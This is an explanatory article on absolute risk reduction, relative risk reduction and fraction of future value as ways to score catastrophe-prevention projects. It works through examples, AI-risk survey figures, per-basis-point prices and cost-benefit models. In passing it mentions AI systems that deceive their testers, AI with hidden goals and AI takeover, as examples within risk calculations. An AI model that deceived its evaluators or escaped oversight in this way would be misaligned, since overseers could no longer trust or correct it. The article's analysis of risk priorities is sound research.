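# Absolute risk reduction, relative risk reduction and fraction of future value as measures of catastrophe prevention

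## What the three measures count, and how they can disagree

Absolute risk reduction, relative risk reduction and fraction of future value measure how much good a project does by preventing catastrophes or by improving the future that follows if humanity avoids them. Absolute risk reduction is the fall in a catastrophe's probability, in percentage points. Relative risk reduction is that fall as a share of the original risk. A project that cuts a risk from 10% to 9% achieves an absolute reduction of 1 percentage point and a relative reduction of one tenth. Fraction of future value is the rise in the expected value of humanity's long-term future, as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. All three apply to work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), on pandemics and on other threats of that size, and they can rank the same projects differently.

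Because budgets are limited, funders need a common measure to compare projects. A funder may have to choose between a team that looks for hidden goals in AI systems and a programme that develops vaccines against engineered viruses, and a researcher choosing a career faces much the same choice. Test results and vaccine doses can't be compared directly, but both projects exist to lower the probability of catastrophe, so that probability can serve as a common scale.

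Intermediate results, such as the number of accidents prevented, are a poor substitute for the three measures, even within a single field. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, describes a hypothetical safety technology that stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt the development of more capable AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The technology prevented an accident, but it may have lowered humanity's chance of survival, because the loss of a city might have led governments to ban the research. The three philosophers do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and preventing it spares its victims.

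### Catastrophe, probability and expected value

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe but permanently lose its chance to develop further. A world war with conventional weapons, however terrible, falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover from it.

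Probabilities in this field are degrees of belief, meaning how confident a person is, given the evidence, that an event will occur. Nobody can work them out by counting how often such an event has happened. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but he still counts it as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule it out on what they knew then. Two well-informed people can therefore hold different probabilities for the same catastrophe without either having miscalculated. An estimate can also fall because of reassuring news, without anyone being safer. A project's score depends on the difference between the probability with the project and the probability without it.

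Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $100 has an expected value of $10. The usual scale for the long-term future assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, though choosing those two points raises its own difficulties.

### Projects A, B and C

Suppose that this century AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and all other causes together carry an independent 5% risk. The chance of avoiding both, S, is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A future without catastrophe could still go badly, so suppose its expected value, F, is 0.40, or 40% of the value of the best feasible future. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is S × F = 0.855 × 0.40 = 0.342, about a third of the best feasible value.

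A funder can pay for one of three equally expensive projects. Project A, perhaps research on controlling AI systems, cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Project B, perhaps defences against pandemics, cuts the risk of catastrophe by any other cause from 5% to 4%. Project C, perhaps an improvement to the institutions that will govern the future, raises the value of a surviving future from 40% to 41% of the best feasible one but prevents no catastrophe.

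Project A raises the chance of escape to 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.8645 and the expected value of the future to 0.3458. Project B raises the chance of escape to 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864 and the expected value to 0.3456. Project C leaves the chance of escape at 0.855 but raises the expected value to 0.855 × 0.41 = 0.35055.

| Project | What changes | Absolute reduction of the risk it acts on | Relative reduction of that risk | Gain in future value |
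|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI risk, 10% to 9% | 1 point | 10% | 0.0038 |
| B | Other risk, 5% to 4% | 1 point | 20% | 0.0036 |
| C | Value of a surviving future, 40% to 41% | 0 | 0 | 0.00855 |

A and B tie on absolute reduction, but B is twice as good as A on relative reduction. C has no value on either measure. Measured by fraction of future value, C adds more than twice as much as either A or B, and A adds slightly more than B. A funder who used only relative reduction would choose B, the project that adds the least to the expected value of the future.

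Of 10,000 equally likely ways for the century to go, humanity escapes catastrophe in 8,550. Project A raises that number by 95 and Project B by 90. B adds slightly fewer because AI is the larger remaining danger and ruins more of the centuries that B spares from other causes. Each rescued century leads to a future worth 0.40 of a best feasible future, so A adds the equivalent of 38 best feasible futures and B adds 36. Project C rescues no centuries, but it adds 0.01 to the value of the future in each of the 8,550 where humanity escapes anyway, for a total equivalent to 85.5 best feasible futures.

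B leads on relative risk reduction only because the risk it acts on is smaller. A reduction of one percentage point removes a fifth of a 5% risk but a tenth of a 10% risk. C scores zero on both absolute and relative risk reduction because neither measures changes in how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided.

This example doesn't show that C is the best kind of project in general. It assumes that a one-point improvement in the future costs as much as a one-point cut in risk, which nobody has established. C's lead also depends on how much room for improvement a surviving future has. If that future were already worth 90% of the best feasible one, each century that A saved would be worth more, and a one-point improvement like C's would only tie with A, at 0.00855 each.

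### The range of current estimates of AI risk

The round 10% in the example is close to the middle of recent expert opinion. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asking how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports the results of the fourth round, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

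The researchers behind these averages disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the 1,321 researchers who answered the question in the 2023 round gave answers ranging from 0% to 100%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%, more than three times the median. The survey is also an imperfect guide to what experts as a whole believe. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts approached in the fourth round replied, and, as Portfolio notes, the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts used to draw up its list.

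Estimates from prominent individuals vary at least as much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gives no figure but thinks an AI catastrophe is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has said 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade alone.

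Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different events and periods. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish between extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a milder loss of political control. They note that a stricter definition of doom gives a lower probability. They also consider the next few thousand years, while Hubinger considers the next ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which summarises a survey from May and June 2026, covers another event, a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of one from any cause at 15%. The figures for rapid progress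 resemble the 10% and 5% in the example, but humanity could recover from many disasters on that scale, and an AI takeover that killed few people would not count as one.

Differences in definition cannot explain the whole range of estimates, because the researchers in the 2023 survey answered the same question and still gave answers from 0% to 100%. Answers also varied widely in a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, which fixed both the outcome (extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future) and the date (before 2050). According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a Swedish university, answered 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and another group thought too little is known for any estimate.

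A model by Cappelen and colleagues suggests how the gap between estimates gets so wide. They suppose that AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards all fail: technical barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on building it, goals that keep it from destroying humanity, and human oversight that catches dangerous systems. Someone who gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed gets a probability of doom of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. At 50% each, the probability is 6.25%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. Each safeguard is nine times more likely to fail in the last case than in the first, which makes doom 6,561 times more likely. Cappelen and colleagues regard the most optimistic case as unreasonable and argue for a risk of at least 5%, but that still allows most possible values.

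In his main experiment, Kauk put the survey question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models have probably absorbed the published polls. Their agreement therefore does little to narrow the range.

Any score that depends on the baseline shares this uncertainty. Suppose the evidence shows that a project removes a tenth of AI risk, whatever that risk is. Its absolute reduction is 0.5 points using the 2023 survey's median, 1.6 points using its mean, and 7 points for a researcher who puts the risk at 70%. When the median rose from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, the project's score in points would have doubled with no change in the project. If a project is instead known to remove exactly 1 point, its relative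 reduction depends on the baseline, and is a fifth if the risk is 5% and a seventieth if it is 70%.

Fraction of future value also depends on the level of AI risk, because Project C adds value only if humanity escapes catastrophe. If Project A still removes 1 point and everything else in the example stays fixed, A's gain is 0.0038 at any level of AI risk, while C's gain shrinks as the risk grows. The two gains are equal when AI risk reaches 60%. A funder who accepts the survey medians should therefore prefer C, but one who shares the view of the most pessimistic Nordic respondents and applies it to the whole century has reason to prefer A.

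## Absolute reduction: percentage points, basis points and microdooms

If a catastrophe has probability r without a project and r′ with it, the project's absolute risk reduction is δ = r − r′. With everything else in the example fixed, Project A's gain is the same at any starting level of AI risk, so δ tracks the project's value exactly.

A research field might reduce a risk by percentage points, but a single project or career usually can't, so funders also use smaller units. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. A microdoom is an absolute reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. A basis point equals 100 microdooms, and a percentage point equals 10,000.

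### Which risk, over what time, and which outcomes

A figure for δ means little until its author says which risk has fallen, over what period, and which outcomes count as a catastrophe. In November 2021 a researcher asked members of the effective altruism movement how much they would pay for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. Several wanted the question clarified first, and one checked that it meant an absolute reduction, such as from 3% to 2.99%. It did, but the wording could also describe a relative reduction, which would lower a 3% risk by only 0.0003 percentage points.

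Another asked about the period, and the researcher settled on the next 100 years, to match the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. The choice matters because total risk grows with the length of the period. A steady risk of 2% a decade adds up to about 18% a century. A project that permanently cuts the risk per decade by a tenth lowers the total by 0.2 percentage points over one decade and about 1.7 over a century. The definition of microdooms has no end date, so two people can agree on how far a project lowers this century's risk and still give microdoom estimates that differ a hundredfold. If danger stays high for many centuries, most of the futures that the project rescues will end in some later catastrophe, and the total risk will hardly fall.

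The score also depends on whether it measures AI risk or total risk. Project A reduces AI risk by one percentage point but total risk by only 0.95 points, because in 5% of the cases where it prevents an AI catastrophe, another kind of catastrophe happens anyway. Reducing one risk by a point reduces total risk by a full point only when the catastrophes are mutually exclusive, like disasters from AI that improves suddenly and disasters from AI that improves slowly. The distinction barely matters when total risk is small.

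The researcher counted permanent dictatorships as catastrophes, along with extinction. The final wording covered any catastrophe that would permanently hold the value of the future below 50% of what it could otherwise have been. One participant objected that humanity may well be heading for less than half of its potential anyway, so it is unclear which two futures the threshold compares. The same participant proposed a cleaner question: how much should a funder pay to deflect a giant asteroid that is approaching Earth, has a 0.01% chance of hitting it and killing everyone, and will not be noticed by anyone else in time? The asteroid is a single, independent risk that arrives soon and would cause extinction. For a disaster that leaves survivors, the funder can ask separately how bad it would be compared with extinction.

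### The expected-value argument

The case for absolute points has three premises:

1. A funder should weigh the value of each outcome by its probability.
2. The gap in value between a future with the catastrophe and a future without it is fixed.
3. The project changes only the probability of the catastrophe.

Let V be the value of the future if humanity avoids the catastrophe, and W its value if humanity doesn't. The expected value of the future is

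(1 − r)V + rW = V − r(V − W).

A project that lowers r by δ raises expected value by δ(V − W). This gain doesn't depend on the starting risk r, so a fall from 60% to 59% is worth as much as a fall from 1% to zero.

Someone who would pay more to reduce a risk from 1% to zero than from 51% to 50% rejects premise 1, because both changes lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The premise also implies that price is proportional to the reduction, however small, and Bostrom relies on this when he attaches great value to a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point. If a basis point is worth $100 million, a thousandth of a basis point is worth $100,000. The researcher who asked for prices accepted this, but didn't see how anyone could estimate such a small effect robustly. At that scale, the time grantmakers spend finding and checking a project is also a large part of its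 cost.

Premise 2 fails when the gap depends on which catastrophe a project prevents or on how much risk remains. Here the gap is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for an AI catastrophe and 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 for any other, so Project A gained slightly more than Project B from the same one-point cut.

Premise 3 fails when a project also changes how good the future is. Suppose a strict surveillance regime cuts AI risk from 10% to 9%, as Project A does, but lowers the value of a surviving future from 40% to 39% of the best feasible one. The expected value of the future falls from 0.342 to about 0.337, even though δ is still one percentage point.

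Both premises fail when a project lowers a risk that recurs. If humanity faces the same risk every year forever, cutting that risk from 0.02% to 0.01% doubles humanity's expected survival from 5,000 years to 10,000. Cutting it from 50.01% to 50%, which is also a reduction of one basis point, adds about three and a half hours.

### What a basis point costs and what it is worth

A funder who accepts the argument can set a maximum price per basis point and support projects that cost less. The price also limits how much to spend on any one risk. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, a funder should spend no more than $1 million on asteroids, even on a project certain to remove the whole risk. Ord's figure for climate change is about one in a thousand, so the limit there is $1 billion.

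The researcher who asked the question in 2021 was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point where the estimate was solid, and leaned towards paying $300 million for urgent grants. At $1 billion, the researcher leaned weakly against funding a project but would still have paid for research into it. The researcher ruled out prices far above $10 billion, and later warned that the figures were off-the-cuff and that nobody should base large decisions on them.

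Others reached their prices by very different routes:

| Method | Calculation | Price of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Count the people now alive, at a charity's cost of saving one life | 7 billion × 0.0001 × $5,000 | $3.5 billion |
| Assume that existential-risk grants save lives 10 to 100 times as cheaply as good global health grants | 800,000 lives × $4,250, divided by 100 or by 10 | $34 million to $340 million |
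| Guess how far risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion of its $50 billion (from 10% to 10.13%) | $2 billion × 0.01 / 0.13 | $154 million |
| Value every future year of 10 billion people at $10,000 each, discounted at 3% a year | 0.0001 × $100 trillion / 0.03 | $333 billion |
| The same, discounted at 0.01% a year | 0.0001 × $100 trillion / 0.0001 | $100 trillion |

The respondent who worked backwards from the quality of grants openly called this a wrong method because it assumed the answer. Another started at $50 million of well-spent money, the price at which they felt comfortable buying a basis point. They then considered whether it would be right to take $100 million away from existing organisations in exchange for a single basis point, decided it plainly would not, and lowered their estimate to $25 million. A later compilation of such figures had medians of $100 million for the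 low estimates, $1 billion for the central ones and $5.17 billion for the high ones.

Much of the spread comes from confusing what a basis point is worth with what a funder needs to pay for one. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review he wrote some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, illustrates the difference with headphones. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500, so paying $6,000 would have been foolish. Calculations that count lives or future years estimate what a basis point is worth, but a philanthropist with a limited budget needs to know the price of the best alternative, which is usually far lower.

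Sempere reviews ten ways to find such a price. Randomised trials are impossible because there is no second world to use as a control. A natural experiment might compare applicants who barely got into a training fellowship with those who barely missed out, but few programmes allow this comparison. Checklists mislead because a project that scores twice as high may not do twice as much good. He recommends estimating intermediate outputs, although comparing different kinds of output still requires a judgment about risk. He also recommends thresholds that make some decisions obvious, and he calculates three.

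Sempere gets his lowest figure by dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk. A community with $10 billion that faces a 20% risk, for instance, would have to average $5 million per basis point to eliminate it. His own inputs give about $5.4 million, and he thinks funders should be eager to take any opportunity that cheap. For his highest figure, he imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. That comes to about $3 billion per basis point, with a range from $400 million to $23 billion, and he would reject anything more expensive as grossly inefficient.

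His estimate for technical AI safety research, which could absorb more money if nothing better turned up, falls between these. It ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. The mean is about $94 billion, because in a few of his simulated cases the research achieves almost nothing and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. The mean number of basis points per million dollars is 0.136, or about $7 million per basis point. A funder who weighs outcomes by probability should use this last average rather than the mean cost, since it gives the expected reduction in risk from a fixed sum.

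### The microdooms in a career

Microdooms are mainly useful for comparing careers. One simple estimate starts from a time when about 350 people worked on AI safety and assumes that growth to 10,000 would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. Divided equally, this is about 10 microdooms for each of the 9,650 newcomers. If the catastrophe would have killed all 8 billion people alive, reducing risk by one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so a career that reduces risk by 10 microdooms would save 80,000.

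*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 400 altogether in 2022. It estimates each organisation's staff largely from the organisation's website and leaves out academics who work on safety outside such organisations. One commenter noticed that the totals for earlier years had risen with each revision and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also puts the total at over a thousand for 2025. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, is confident that the number working on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands.

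If risk falls linearly as workers join, updating the current workforce from 350 to 1,100 doesn't change the estimate of 10.4 microdooms per worker. The 750 people who joined after the first 350 removed about 0.8 percentage points of risk, and the 8,900 still to come will remove the other 9.2. If someone instead makes a new estimate that growth from 1,100 to 10,000 would remove 10 points, each new worker removes 11.2 microdooms, which implies that workers become more useful as their number grows. The linear assumption leaves out the more likely possibility that the early workers took the most valuable problems.

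A version with diminishing returns does respond to the count. Suppose that 100,000 workers would cut risk by 20 points, and that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of workers n:

δ(n) = 0.20 × ln(1 + n) / ln(100,001).

| Workers already in the field | Microdooms from one more, straight line | Microdooms from one more, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.4 | 49 |
| 1,100 | 10.4 | 16 |
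| 2,200 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 5,000 | 10.4 | 3.5 |

On the logarithmic curve, one more worker was worth three times as much at the field's old size as at its 2025 size, or six times as much if the true 2025 size was twice the count. This ratio may grow quickly, since 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, though not all of them will stay in the field.

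The guess about the total reduction matters more than the shape of the curve, and nobody has measured what 10,000 safety workers would achieve. If they would cut risk by 1 percentage point rather than 10, each newcomer on the straight line reduces it by 1 microdoom. Both versions also require AI risk to be high already. A researcher who accepts the 5% median from the 2023 survey can't also believe in a 10-point reduction. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. If growth to 10,000 workers raised the risk by 2 points, each newcomer would increase it by about 2 microdooms.

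An average is also a poor guide to any one person's effect. Suppose the original 350 workers had together removed 10 points, and a tenth of them accounted for 90% of the effect. The mean would be 286 microdooms each, but the median worker would have removed only 31, and even the worker at the 90th percentile, with 269, would be below the mean. If the same total were spread over 1,100 people in the same proportions, the median would drop to about 10. Employers also choose between candidates, so a new worker's δ is the difference between what that person achieves and what the next applicant would have achieved in the same job.

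*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* multiplies assumptions about AI risk, the tractability of the problem, the population at stake, and replacement, meaning the chance that someone else would have done the work. It estimates that one more early-career researcher is worth as much as a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's recommended global health charities. The author considers the inputs very conservative but endorses the result only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The straight-line estimate gives a similar figure. Ten microdooms save 80,000 lives in expectation, which is $400 million at $5,000 a life, or $10 million a year over a 40-year career. The agreement is weak evidence, since both calculations depend on guesses about how much the work lowers the risk.

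### Counting only people now alive

Much of the writing on existential risk stresses the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Two arguments from ordinary economics support far more spending even without counting those people.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a statistical life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, spreading this sum over that period comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

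The $100,000 is the most that removing the risk would be worth, and the right amount to spend depends on what money can achieve. Jones models a single AI catastrophe that may strike at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income to spend on prevention, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of annual consumption, so a value of $10 million becomes about 180. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so a society should spend about 1.8% of its income. Effectiveness is a relative measure, so it must be multiplied by the risk to give the absolute fall in the chance of death, which is needed to value the lives saved.

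In his full baseline, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk between 0% and 2% and widely varied the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, and was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

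The zeros come from cases where the first dollar of prevention buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline it buys about three dollars' worth. If spending were five times less effective, or the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy less than one, and people would do better to consume the money. Other existential risks could also weaken the case for spending, since people who may soon die of something else gain less from surviving AI, but Jones expects the effect to be small.

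Jones's finding that most scenarios justify spending 1% of GDP depends on the ranges he chose. His range for the risk looks cautious compared with the survey medians of 5% and 10%, and when he widened it to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7%. He had no comparable evidence for the effectiveness of prevention. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk or almost none of it, and his simulations treat every value from zero to 99% as equally likely. His argument therefore supports finding out what prevention can achieve more strongly than it supports any particular budget.

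In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to a list of measures that includes better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a 17% risk of such an event within a century, or about 1.85% within a decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

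They expect the measures to cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. At least five in every nine people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

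The argument depends on the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic, but they offer no measurement. On their most cautious inputs, the measures break even at about 0.06 points, so the benefits would still cover the costs if the true effect were a little over half of what they claim, but not if it were a tenth. With the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

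Under the cautious assumptions, the US government could pay about $65 billion per basis point and still break even, several hundred times the $100 million that the researcher in 2021 was comfortable paying. The two basis points measure different catastrophes over different periods, but most of the gap comes from how much each payer would spend to save a life. The government accepts safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved, while a donor can save a life through a global health charity for about $5,000 and should expect catastrophe prevention to save lives about as cheaply.

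Absolute points suit these calculations because the expected number of deaths averted is δ multiplied by the number of people who would have died. Each person gains a chance to live out the rest of their life, and the value of that life doesn't depend on the size of the initial risk or on the dangers humanity will face in 500 years. The expected-value argument's premise of a fixed gap, which is doubtful for the long-term future, is therefore close to true for people now alive, though some of them will die of other causes first. In the projection Shulman and Thornley use, 6.45% of living Americans do so within the decade. Agencies also derive the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid very small risks, often around one in 10,000. Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger, where people would run out of money long before paying the full price, although his model allows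 for this by making each further cut in consumption more painful.

But a calculation about present lives does not measure existential risk. A pandemic that killed 5 billion people would count almost in full even if humanity later recovered, while an AI takeover that killed nobody would count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley accept this restriction because they think a democracy would reject the alternative, which would impose heavy taxes and strict limits on technology for the sake of people who don't yet exist. They argue that governments guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The main exception they discuss is refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would do little for most people now alive, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund them only as far as present citizens are willing to pay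 for the long-term future.

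## Relative reduction: the share of a risk removed

If a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe from r to r′, its relative risk reduction is

f = (r − r′) / r.

The numerator of f is the absolute reduction δ, so δ = f × r, and the project leaves a risk of (1 − f) × r. The value of f is 1 if the project eliminates the risk, 0 if it leaves the risk unchanged, and negative if it makes the catastrophe more likely.

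The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a "10% reduction" in an 80% risk can mean a relative reduction, to 72%, or an absolute one, to 70%. He considers the relative meaning the usual one, but notes that Bostrom's argument that tiny reductions have great value requires the absolute meaning. If the reductions were relative, Bostrom would have to multiply the benefit by the initial risk.

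### A share of one risk or of all risk

The relative reduction f is a share of some risk, and the choice of which risk can change how projects rank. Project B's relative reduction was twice Project A's, but the two figures were shares of different risks. A lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe from 14.5% to 13.55%, and B lowers it only to 13.6%. As shares of total risk, A removes 6.6% and B removes 6.2%. Shares of the same total risk always rank projects in the same order as the absolute reductions in that risk.

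Defining the risk more narrowly can also raise a project's f. Suppose that AI systems that deceive their testers account for 2 of the 10 points of AI risk, and that Project A's whole effect comes from catching such systems. A's one-point cut then removes half of the risk from deceptive AI, a tenth of AI risk and about a fifteenth of all existential risk, and all three figures are correct.

### What a tenfold cut is worth

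In a responsible scaling policy, an AI company states publicly which dangerous capabilities it will test for, which protective measures each requires, and when it will pause development because those measures aren't ready. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop and promote these policies, thought that a very good one, implemented effectively, could cut risk perhaps tenfold (*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, 2023). He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, so that companies would either manage the danger or see that they had to stop.

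A tenfold cut is an f of 0.9, and its worth depends on the starting risk:

| Risk before | Risk after a tenfold cut | Absolute reduction | Worth at $100 million per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45 points | $450 billion |
| 10% | 1% | 9 points | $90 billion |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | $9 billion |

Supporters of these policies disagree about which row applies, and one may be unsure. That advocate's essay, *We're not ready*, puts the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers build sufficiently advanced AI soon, using roughly today's approach. Across that range, a tenfold cut in risk would remove between 9 and 81 percentage points.

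An f of 0.9 also doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Christiano thought it reasonable to complain that a private company that causes a 1% risk of extinction is not behaving responsibly, even if the risk would otherwise have been 10%. He expected a durable, global and well-enforced pause to reduce the risk further, though it would have a high cost and face serious political obstacles.

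The tenfold figure depends on companies adopting very good policies and following them, which was Christiano's main worry. If there were a one-in-five chance of that, and weaker policies achieved nothing, the expected f would be 0.18 rather than 0.9. The condition now looks harder to meet because Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Christiano had called Anthropic's first policy a significant step in the right direction. It is also possible that f is negative, meaning that the policies increase the risk. A critic who replied to Christiano argued that they create a perception of safety and distract governments from stricter rules. Christiano expected them to make regulation easier, and wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought otherwise.

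### The medical precedent

Doctors have long had to deal with the same ambiguity. Medical researchers use absolute risk reduction and relative risk reduction in the same senses as here, and add a third measure, the number needed to treat. This is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, and it gives the number of patients a doctor must treat, on average, to prevent one bad outcome. Suppose that two drugs each halve the risk of a heart attack, but in different groups of patients:

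| | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 point | 100 |
| Second drug | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 points | 10 |

If each drug also causes serious bleeding in 3% of patients, giving the first drug to 100 people prevents one heart attack and causes three bleeds. Giving them the second drug prevents ten heart attacks and also causes three bleeds. Either drug could truthfully be advertised as halving the risk of a heart attack.

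CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised trials, recommends that researchers give both the relative and the absolute effect for yes-or-no outcomes such as death. Patients need the absolute figure to weigh a treatment's benefit against its side effects, and doctors and lay people tend to overestimate the benefit when they see only the relative figure. But an absolute reduction from one trial may not apply to patients who start at a different risk, while the relative reduction often stays roughly the same. A doctor can therefore take f from a trial, estimate r from a patient's age and medical history, and multiply them to estimate that patient's absolute reduction. If a patient has an 8% risk, a drug that halves it lowers it by 4 percentage points.

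The analogy with medicine is limited because there is only one humanity. If a hospital treats 1,000 people with the first drug, it can expect about ten fewer heart attacks, and a trial can check this against an untreated group. A one-percentage-point cut in existential risk also has a number needed to treat of 100, but humanity will either survive or not, and we couldn't tell from either outcome how much a project had changed the odds. Doctors also know from many trials that relative effects often carry over between groups with different starting risks, but for existential risk this is an assumption.

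### How people judge proportions

Psychologists have found that the share of a risk removed can sway people even when the number of lives saved is the same. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, called this psychophysical numbing. They compared it to sensory perception, in which a fixed change in brightness is easier to see in dim light than in bright light.

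In the first of three studies, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being officials in a small developing country. The students compared a transport project and an employment project with two programmes for Rwandan refugees. Each refugee programme would provide enough clean water to save 4,500 people from cholera, but one would serve a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The students rated their preferences from −6 to 6, with positive scores favouring the refugee programme over the domestic project. The average was 0.45 for the programme in the small camp and −0.20 for the one in the large camp. When asked directly, 44% thought it better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger. Students could have preferred the smaller camp because a larger one might have a higher risk of riots or reinfection, but few mentioned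 either.

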